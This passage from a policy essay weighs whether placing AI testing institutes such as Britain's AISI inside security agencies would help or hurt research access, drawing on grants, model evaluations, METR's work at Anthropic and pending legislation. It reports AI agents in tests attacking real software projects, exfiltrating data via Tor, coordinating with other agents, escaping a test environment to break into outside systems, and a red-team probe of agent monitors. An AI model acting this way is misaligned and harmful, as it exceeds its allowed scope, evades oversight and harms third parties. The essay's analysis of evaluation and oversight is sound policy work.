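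The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the three. Its awards average about £450,000, while the other two offer at most £200,000. AISI shortlisted 101 applications for the 60 awards. The programme began with just over £15 million and grew as more partners joined. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the programme also had £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. Applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed it for safety or security. This support is generous by academic standards, but it does not include access to unreleased models.

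Talk of collective security does not seem to have narrowed the research. According to the AI Security Institute, one team at Stanford is trying to make AI training outcomes more predictable. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, is developing a model trained not to pursue aims of its own. All three projects would fit in a programme that never mentioned security. Some applicants may have described work they already wanted to do in terms of security, as the Navy's oceanographers did.

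The three programmes moved AISI's grant money sharply from social questions to loss of control. Much of the shift came from new money, given by companies and philanthropists who joined a fund for alignment and might not have paid for research on AI in the courts. Only the government's own contribution could have gone to other subjects, and the awards announcement does not give that amount.

The expansion may not last. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for the next round would open that summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It does expect to offer other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI did not become a research funder at all, since this could overstretch its technical staff. They have a point, because every shortlisted applicant takes up the time of a researcher who could be testing models.

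### CAISI's public record

The American record is too thin for a similar count. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint evaluations of two unreleased American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since CAISI took over in June 2025, its known assessments have mostly been of Chinese models. In the latest, in July 2026, CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

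These published assessments match CAISI's mandate, but they are a small and probably unrepresentative part of its work. CAISI can more easily publish a comparison that makes American companies look good than a test of an unreleased American model. Even without results, a list of the subjects of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May would show far more about its priorities than the published assessments do.

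### Has security crowded out safety research?

The British evidence on loss of control points the other way. AISI published 17 posts on the subject after the renaming and devoted its largest grant programme to it. Both institutes can easily describe this research as security work. When agents attack real software projects without being told to, as they did in AISI's tests in July, alignment researchers and cyber defenders are studying the same event. In the 100-day example, an institute that took this view would move alignment into the 70 reserved days, where it would compete with work on hacking and weapons.

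AISI created a societal resilience team in 2025 and published more on social effects than before, but it has not repeated the grants that paid outsiders to study them. Hiring may explain how it could do more security work without cutting its other research. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. If the share working on social questions had fallen from 20% to 10%, for example, their number would still have risen from about six to ten.

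Some social subjects are also easier than others to present as security problems. One of the systemic grants went to the Alan Turing Institute for a study of AI-made disinformation during security incidents and the risk of public disorder, which a security official would immediately see as useful. It is much harder to present a recruitment model's bias against women as a national security threat.

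Funders other than security agencies also overlook fairness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the industry-backed fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of agents and synthetic content. The fund did not need an intelligence agency to request these subjects, so AISI's similar choice is weak evidence that GCHQ or any other agency chose AISI's subjects.

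The argument that a subject was shut out is strongest for bias research, because ministers openly excluded it and sent the work to a separate scheme on fairness. A decline wouldn't be visible on the blog, since none of the 25 earlier posts was mainly about bias either. Researchers in the fairness scheme may get money, but they have lost their claim on the British institute that sees models before release. That early access matters because a developer can correct an unfair model more cheaply before launch than afterwards.

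## Whether security housing strengthens or weakens research access

If the British government moved AISI into GCHQ, AISI's testers might see new models sooner but publish less about them. Supporters would stress the earlier access, opponents would stress that people outside the institute would learn less, and both could be right.

### The case for

The argument for security housing has three premises and a conclusion:

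1. The most informative tests use unreleased models with their refusals and filters switched off.
2. Developers lend such models only to bodies that can protect them.
3. Security agencies bring protection, expertise and political weight.
4. Putting an access intermediary inside a security agency therefore increases research access.

AISI's hardest hacking test so far is good evidence that access to unreleased, unfiltered models matters. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a well-defended company network in which the designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra tests took place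 between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168, compared with almost 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A researcher who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have wrongly concluded that the network could keep AI hackers out. Open-weight models would probably have led to the same mistake, because they trailed closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months. The AI Security Institute based that estimate on progress up to February 2026, and warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jumps closed models had made since.

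Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two limits of the test: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Tests without safeguards also reveal little about how the product on sale behaves, so someone studying how a chatbot influences voters needs the version voters use. The premise therefore holds for research on dangerous abilities and on bad behaviour that filters would hide, but not for safety research in general.

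To protect their models, developers have accepted arrangements other than lending them to a security agency. The non-profit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic therefore doesn't have to send the model elsewhere. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy.

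A supporter of security housing could reply that METR's access is incomplete. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models when it studied the company this autumn. A developer might also want much stronger protection before letting outsiders run an unfiltered hacking model on their own computers, as AISI does.

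### The incident of July 2026

AISI's protection failed in the summer of 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had used its status as a "trusted testing partner" to turn off the developers' cyber filters, and had left the agents connected to the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

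Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI ran that model 43 times, so about one run in five went wrong, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the attempt to get malicious code into a software project, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

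Most of the causes that AISI identified were mistakes any evaluator could make, though an intelligence agency might have noticed sooner. Staff had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Developers had similar accidents at about the same time. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed serious failures to contain their agents that summer. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

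AISI responded by tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring, and checking that each task can be solved as intended. It described its security changes and the work still to do in an update on 1 October. AISI already works with the NCSC, so it can get expert help with containment without becoming part of GCHQ.

OpenAI still trusted AISI after the incident. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release with the cyber filters off, according to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026). This time other AI models simulated the whole setting, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 that September, but it never linked this to the incident.

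### Expertise and political weight

A civilian institute can often draw on a security agency's expertise. AISI built the Zero Energy network with SpecterOps, a private security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Even in nuclear work, where such help is harder to get, the NNSA helped Anthropic directly, without working through an institute of its own.

A better reason for security housing is political weight. AISI could do little when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it, and the interruption lasted at least 17 days. GCHQ has a much older and closer relationship with the NSA than AISI has with any American agency, and in December the NCSC learned of the encryption discovery through classified channels. An AISI inside GCHQ might have persuaded Washington to make an exception.

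But anything AISI received through those channels would have come with duties of secrecy. The access would have helped cleared British officials advise ministers. Academics outside government would have benefited only if AISI could share the model or publish its findings, and there is no reason in the argument to expect either. Its conclusion about "research access" follows only if the government's testers count as the researchers.

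### The case against

Opponents can argue as follows:

1. Research needs publication, replication and a wide pool of researchers.
2. Security housing restricts all three.
3. Access that researchers cannot report or share does little for research.
4. Security housing therefore weakens research access, even if the institute itself sees more models.

Cyber testing shows why replication matters. GPT-6 Astra appeared extremely capable on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests AI systems, reports more mixed results. In one of Irregular's test suites, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. Both testers found a large improvement, but someone who read only one tester's results would have a poor idea of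 its size.

Cleared teams could check each other's work in secret, but this would catch fewer errors than open publication, because teams with the same employer and training are likely to overlook the same things. Irregular and AISI are not completely separate either, since they have worked together on cyber testing.

It is harder to show that security housing restricts publication, because no institute inside a security agency has published a test comparable to AISI's. The NCSC's involvement evidently did not prevent AISI from releasing *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the full paper on Zero Energy, 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also issued a 35-page technical report on the July incident, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

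Civilian institutes also withhold many of their results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had evaluated 22 unnamed models and published only two detailed evaluations. A low publication rate is therefore weak evidence of a security agency's influence.

### What METR could and could not publish

METR's work at Anthropic is the best recent example of secrecy without security housing. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The staff time adds up to roughly half a year of one person's work.

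METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On one measure, the pace had risen 1.9-fold, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it on a majority of the most informative evidence, so readers cannot check that evidence. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both. Nothing METR published suggests that a security agency asked for the redactions.

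A fair test of the case against security housing would therefore compare a security agency's secrecy with the secrecy a developer already imposes. Moving the evaluator into GCHQ would not make a page of evidence more secret if Anthropic would have removed that page anyway.

Opponents still have a strong reply, because METR had several freedoms that classification could take away. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

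METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access later in the year. This shows that a private body can criticise a developer and keep its access. One case doesn't prove that other companies would behave the same way, and Anthropic had something to gain from an evaluator the public believed.

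Anthropic's arrangement with METR admitted only a handful of people from one organisation, so it is a poor substitute for a wide pool of researchers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment from the published version. Housing the access broker in a national security agency would probably narrow the pool further, because clearance can take longer than the research and nationality rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people.

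Access can still be useful for research when researchers can't report on it. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could have fixed them even if METR had never mentioned the exercise publicly. But private findings mainly help the company that receives them. By writing about the work, METR gave other developers a reason to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

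### Five institutes compared

Governments have put their institutes in very different places, so a comparison might show whether security housing goes with better access.

| Institute | Where it sits | Known access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Science ministry, due to move to the Cabinet Office | Unreleased models, some with safeguards off, by agreement with developers | Full reports on some tests, research papers, software and an account of its own accident |
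| America's CAISI | NIST, a civilian standards agency | Agreements with five developers; models with safeguards reduced; classified testing | Mostly assessments of Chinese models since mid-2025; little on unreleased American ones |
| France's INESIA | Steered by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, jointly with the economy ministry | Little public information | Little on individual frontier models |
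| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Little public information | Research and joint tests with other countries' institutes |
| Germany's AI Security Institute | Begun inside the national cyber agency and the network regulator | Still being set up | Too new to judge |

The two institutes with the best-documented access are both in civilian departments. The UK's AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, a year before ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. So security housing is not necessary for deep access. Five institutes are too few to show whether it would increase or reduce access. Britain has a large budget and is home to Google DeepMind, and the United States is home to most of the other leading developers. Either fact could explain the pattern as well as housing does.

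France should be the most useful case, because INESIA is the only one of the five under a secretariat whose main task is defence and security. But the secretariat coordinates several existing organisations, including France's cyber agency, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory, instead of running one laboratory with its own testers. If INESIA's results are hard to find, this structure could be the reason, rather than a security official's decision to withhold them.

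CAISI's record suggests that an institution's parent department is an unreliable guide to its openness. One would normally expect a standards agency to explain its methods, but when CAISI signed its latest agreements, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use.

Germany's experience suggests that some kinds of security housing could put developers off. Its National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, and a small core was operating by early August. That core draws on the Federal Office for Information Security, which defends German networks, and on the regulator that helps enforce the European Union's AI Act. LawAI argues that an institute so close to bodies with enforcement powers may struggle to get confidential access. A developer could worry, for example, that the regulator would use voluntarily shared test results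 to start a case against it.

This is a prediction, since the institute has no record yet. It concerns the cyber agency's enforcement powers more than secrecy, so a developer might worry less about an intelligence agency that has no power to punish it. Proposals for the German institute try to combine organisational independence with close ties to national security bodies.

### Whose access would change

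Security housing would probably help the government's own testers a little. It could make secret reference material easier to use and help in a dispute with an allied government. The gain would be small because civilian institutes already receive unfiltered models and can bring in security specialists. The United States has run classified testing through CAISI without moving the centre out of NIST. The gain would be largest for testing related to nuclear weapons and attacks on classified networks, and close to zero for research on whether models deceive their users.

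Moving AISI into a security agency would probably reduce outside researchers' access, though at first by less than critics fear, because few outsiders can reach unreleased models through AISI now. Researchers would lose AISI's detailed papers, free testing software and the chance to work with its staff if the agency restricted these. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the July incident independently, but an institute inside GCHQ would find it much harder to let uncleared people read its logs.

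The outsiders with the deepest access got it from developers, and housing AISI elsewhere would not directly change those arrangements. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An official could still interfere with such work by asking a developer to delay it, even without control of an institute.

For institutes in other countries, the effect depends on which government houses them. An institute that joins its own country's intelligence service may benefit from that service's alliances. Britain and Australia have shared intelligence with the United States for decades through the Five Eyes alliance, but France, Germany and Singapore are not members. Australia's institute might therefore gain from security housing in a way that Singapore's could not.

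Security control in the developers' home country is more likely to reduce foreign access, as AISI found when the White House asked developers to hold models back. Agreements between institutes give limited protection against such requests. AISI said the agreement Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 covered sharing access to models, but AISI still lost access in 2026. Its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute was described more narrowly, as cooperation on testing practice and sharing research findings. LawAI warns that without its own testing capacity, Germany will depend on what institutes abroad are willing to share. Findings are useful to a country in that position, but its scientists cannot rerun tests on models that only its allies have.

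## Rules that could limit security influence

An institute in any department can adopt rules that limit a security agency's influence. Someone outside the institute must enforce each rule, because the institute may depend on the agency for staff, expertise or models.

| Form of influence | Rule | Possible enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy spreads into open research | Separate classified and open programmes | An independent inspector with clearance |
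| Findings disappear or come out late | Publication by default after a fixed review period | The courts |
| Researchers are shut out | Written reasons and an appeal | A panel with some cleared members |
| Security questions take all the time | A reserved share of access for other questions | The legislature's auditor |
| Officials choose partners privately | Published criteria for trusted partners | The courts |
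| Nobody can see any of this happening | Annual figures | A legislative committee |

### Open work and publication

An intermediary with separate programmes would give its classified tests their own staff, rooms and budget. Everything else would stay open, and a project could move into the classified programme only after an official had written down which part was classified and why. The US Energy Department, which makes nuclear weapons, already does something similar with supercomputers. Its weapons scientists use classified machines at laboratories such as Livermore, while outside researchers, including foreigners, compete for time on open machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne.

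In its 2019 report for the National Science Foundation, *Fundamental Research Security*, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, endorsed the line that NSDD-189 draws between classified and open work. It advised against creating a restricted category between the two. It wanted universities and funders to treat undisclosed foreign ties as possible breaches of research integrity. JASON also found that the scale of the foreign threat was poorly understood, so it based its advice more on principle than on measurement.

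An agency could get round the boundary by calling open work "sensitive", a label that needs no classification decision. It could also move the newest models and best testers to the classified side, leaving the open programme with little to do. The inspector would therefore need to check the paperwork and compare the models and staff in each programme.

A workable publication rule might give security reviewers 45 days from the end of testing, plus one 45-day extension if a senior official gives written reasons. The institute would then publish unless someone had formally classified the material or a contract forbade it. A security agency with objections would have to act before the deadline, whereas under NIST's 1989 agreement with the NSA, NIST had to wait while the two disagreed.

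Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, offers a partial precedent. The prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work, but the committee must state in its report whether anything has been left out. There is no deadline for publication. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, and the public saw it nine months later, partly because Parliament had to form a new committee after an election.

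Reviewers could evade a 90-day deadline by classifying a whole report on the last day, or by asking for more experiments so that testing never officially ends. Some longer delays would be justified. For example, a water company may need a year to replace faulty controllers. In such cases, an institute should be able to withhold the attack method until a stated date while publishing the rest.

### Applicants, priorities and partners

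A refused applicant would receive a written reason within 30 days, including whether a security body had advised against the application. Silence would count as a refusal, so the applicant could appeal. American classification rules contain a similar safeguard for people with clearance. An official who believes something is wrongly classified can challenge the decision, and can go to an interagency panel if the agency has not answered within 120 days. Most of the panel's members come from agencies that classify information, yet it has released at least part of the disputed text in most of the cases it has decided. Its weakness is that appeals can wait for years.

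Some reasons for refusing access will be secret. In certain British cases, the court appoints a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. This is much better than having no hearing, though much worse than an open one. An institute could most easily hide its real reasons by citing "limited capacity" for every refusal. An appeal panel could detect this by checking whether the institute had accepted weaker applications in the same month.

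Reserving a share of testing time for outside scientists would protect subjects that no security body had asked about. An institute could set aside a fifth of its testing days and let these scientists choose how to use them. This is a modest request, since the Energy Department's INCITE programme allocates up to 60% of the time on the department's open supercomputers through outside review. An institute could still fill the reserved days with old models, or hand over a new one only two days before release, so the auditor should count unreleased models and models with safeguards off separately. If an unusually dangerous model arrived, security testers could borrow reserved days, provided they returned them within the year.

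The scientists who choose the projects also need protection. On the US biosecurity advisory board, which reviewed the bird flu papers, outside experts vote and federal agencies send non-voting members. That is a sensible way to hear from a security agency without giving it control. But officials appoint the experts, and in 2014 they replaced 11 of the board's original members at once. Fixed, overlapping terms would slow such a change.

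Trusted partners need criteria that applicants can read. These could cover the defensive or research purpose, the applicant's ability to protect the model, and conflicts of interest. The best example to follow is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose July text would license independent verification organisations to assess AI companies. Officials would have to consult the public on the licensing rules, make specified findings before granting a licence, and revoke it on listed grounds. A vague criterion such as "the national interest" would still leave room for the favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears.

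Annual figures would show how often an institute refused applications, how long its reviews took, how many reports it withheld, and how often a security body had asked for a refusal, delay or withholding. In the United States, the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, published yearly counts of classification decisions for decades. It dropped them in the late 2010s because agencies' numbers were unreliable. Institutes would therefore need to define their terms before counting. Otherwise, an institute could lower its refusal rate by persuading applicants to withdraw.

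The figures would also have to include officials' requests to developers, because a developer can turn a researcher away without giving a reason. American technology companies are already allowed to publish the number of national security demands they receive for customer data, in bands such as 0 to 99. Bands that wide would be useless here, because one request was enough to interrupt AISI's access to new models.

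### One application under the rules

Suppose the Leeds group joins three researchers in Toronto. Three of the seven are British, three are Canadian, and the doctoral student is Chinese. They ask AISI for 20 days with an unreleased American model whose refusals have been removed. They would spend 12 days testing whether it helps a novice attack a water plant and eight testing whether it hides its actions from the people monitoring it. AISI has 100 testing days and reserves 20 of them for questions that no security body has raised.

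| Decision | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | The NCSC wants to study water plants itself, so the whole application waits | The eight days on hidden actions come from the reserved share; the other 12 still wait |
| Clearance | All seven need it | Only people who see details of real plants need it |
| The doctoral student | AISI drops her without explanation | She gets a reason and can appeal |
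| Publication | Officials can delay both papers indefinitely | The paper on hidden actions appears within 45 days; the water paper within 90, without the attack method |
| A refusal by the developer | Nobody outside learns why | It stands, but any official request behind it enters the annual figures |

The team gets eight days, less than half the time it asked for, and only if the developer agrees. But those days go to the question no agency was studying, and people who never needed secret material would no longer have to wait for clearance.

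Several security objections still apply. An unfiltered model with hacking skills can attack real people by accident, as one did in AISI's tests in July, so the team should work on AISI's isolated machines rather than a server in Leeds. The one or two members who handle classified details of real plants need clearance. If the model's answers could contain controlled technology, the student may need an American licence, which no British appeal panel can grant. Risk-based vetting could justify denying her access to the weights while letting her design the experiments and analyse harmless results.

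Under these rules, an objection based only on the team's nationality or on the subject's general sensitivity would fail. An official would have to say what harm a particular test or sentence would cause.

### Three proposals in Congress

No American law yet requires any of this. As the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out, only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

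| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version revised in November; not law | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December; not law | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Congress's current two-year term ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

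The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the best indication of how such a law would treat secrecy. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The largest developers would have to give verification organisations access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. Each organisation would have to report at least every six months and describe any serious limit on its access. METR could describe such limits at Anthropic under an agreement between the two, but the Act would make reporting them a legal duty.

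The developer would then have 30 days to publish the report. It could remove material for reasons including trade secrets and national security, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. A researcher could not start that review, and could not obtain the report through a freedom of information request because the text exempts it from such requests.

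Another exception would let a developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons postpone its public report until a wider release, as long as it gave the report to the Under Secretary immediately. If only approved partners had access to the model for six months, the public could have no information about its risks during that time.

These provisions give universities no general right of access. A verification organisation could hire a university laboratory for specialised work, and the sections on audits and verification contain no nationality or clearance requirement. But the laboratory would have to meet the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules as the organisation that hired it. Academics paid by AI companies might not qualify, depending on how officials wrote those rules.

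The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on how the power was used.

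Anthropic had no such hearing in June, when Lutnick restricted its models. Lutnick runs Commerce, a civilian department, so giving that department the power would not have prevented the restriction, though the duty to justify the restriction might have shortened it. However, the July text lets the Secretary restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons", which could include foreign citizens. The emergency procedure also rules out other powers only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could still try export controls on other grounds.

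The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A public licensing law could at least give anyone refused something to challenge. The effect on researchers would depend largely on whether giving them a model to test counted as a release. The July FRONTIER text avoids this problem because its definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

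Government testers would gain most from the SAFE AI Act because they would work inside the companies and examine models even before internal use. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes commitments to more transparency from the companies, strong oversight and due process, but these are not the same as letting a university repeat a test. The Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on 19 November, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so there is time to add a reserved share or a right of appeal.

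Congress could also give the civilian regulator enough money to question a security agency's advice. An earlier draft, summarised by Rep. Obernolte's office, would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times what it receives now.

Even a well-funded regulator in the Commerce Department might have to compete with the intelligence agencies. In October the White House put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If it also decides which auditors are acceptable, an intelligence chief could control who does the audits before Congress has passed any criteria.

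California may move faster. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state has proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories, and that its governor-elect plans to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. A state monitor would be further from the intelligence agencies but would have no classified knowledge of weapons.

### A British statute

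In November 2024, Peter Kyle said the government would legislate to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government had not introduced such a bill by early December 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that even widening AISI's remit to support private testing firms would need a political decision.

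A statute could strengthen AISI's claim to model access while making its decisions harder to examine. When Parliament created the research funder ARIA by law in 2022, for example, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act and let ministers give it directions on national security grounds. Parliament could keep AISI open to scrutiny by leaving it under the Act, requiring it to publish by default, and making ministers report every security direction to a committee.

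The Intelligence and Security Committee is the obvious choice to examine secret directions because its members can see classified material. But in 2025 it complained that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees. AISI is moving to the same department, so the committee would need its own staff and budget before it could convincingly police security influence there.
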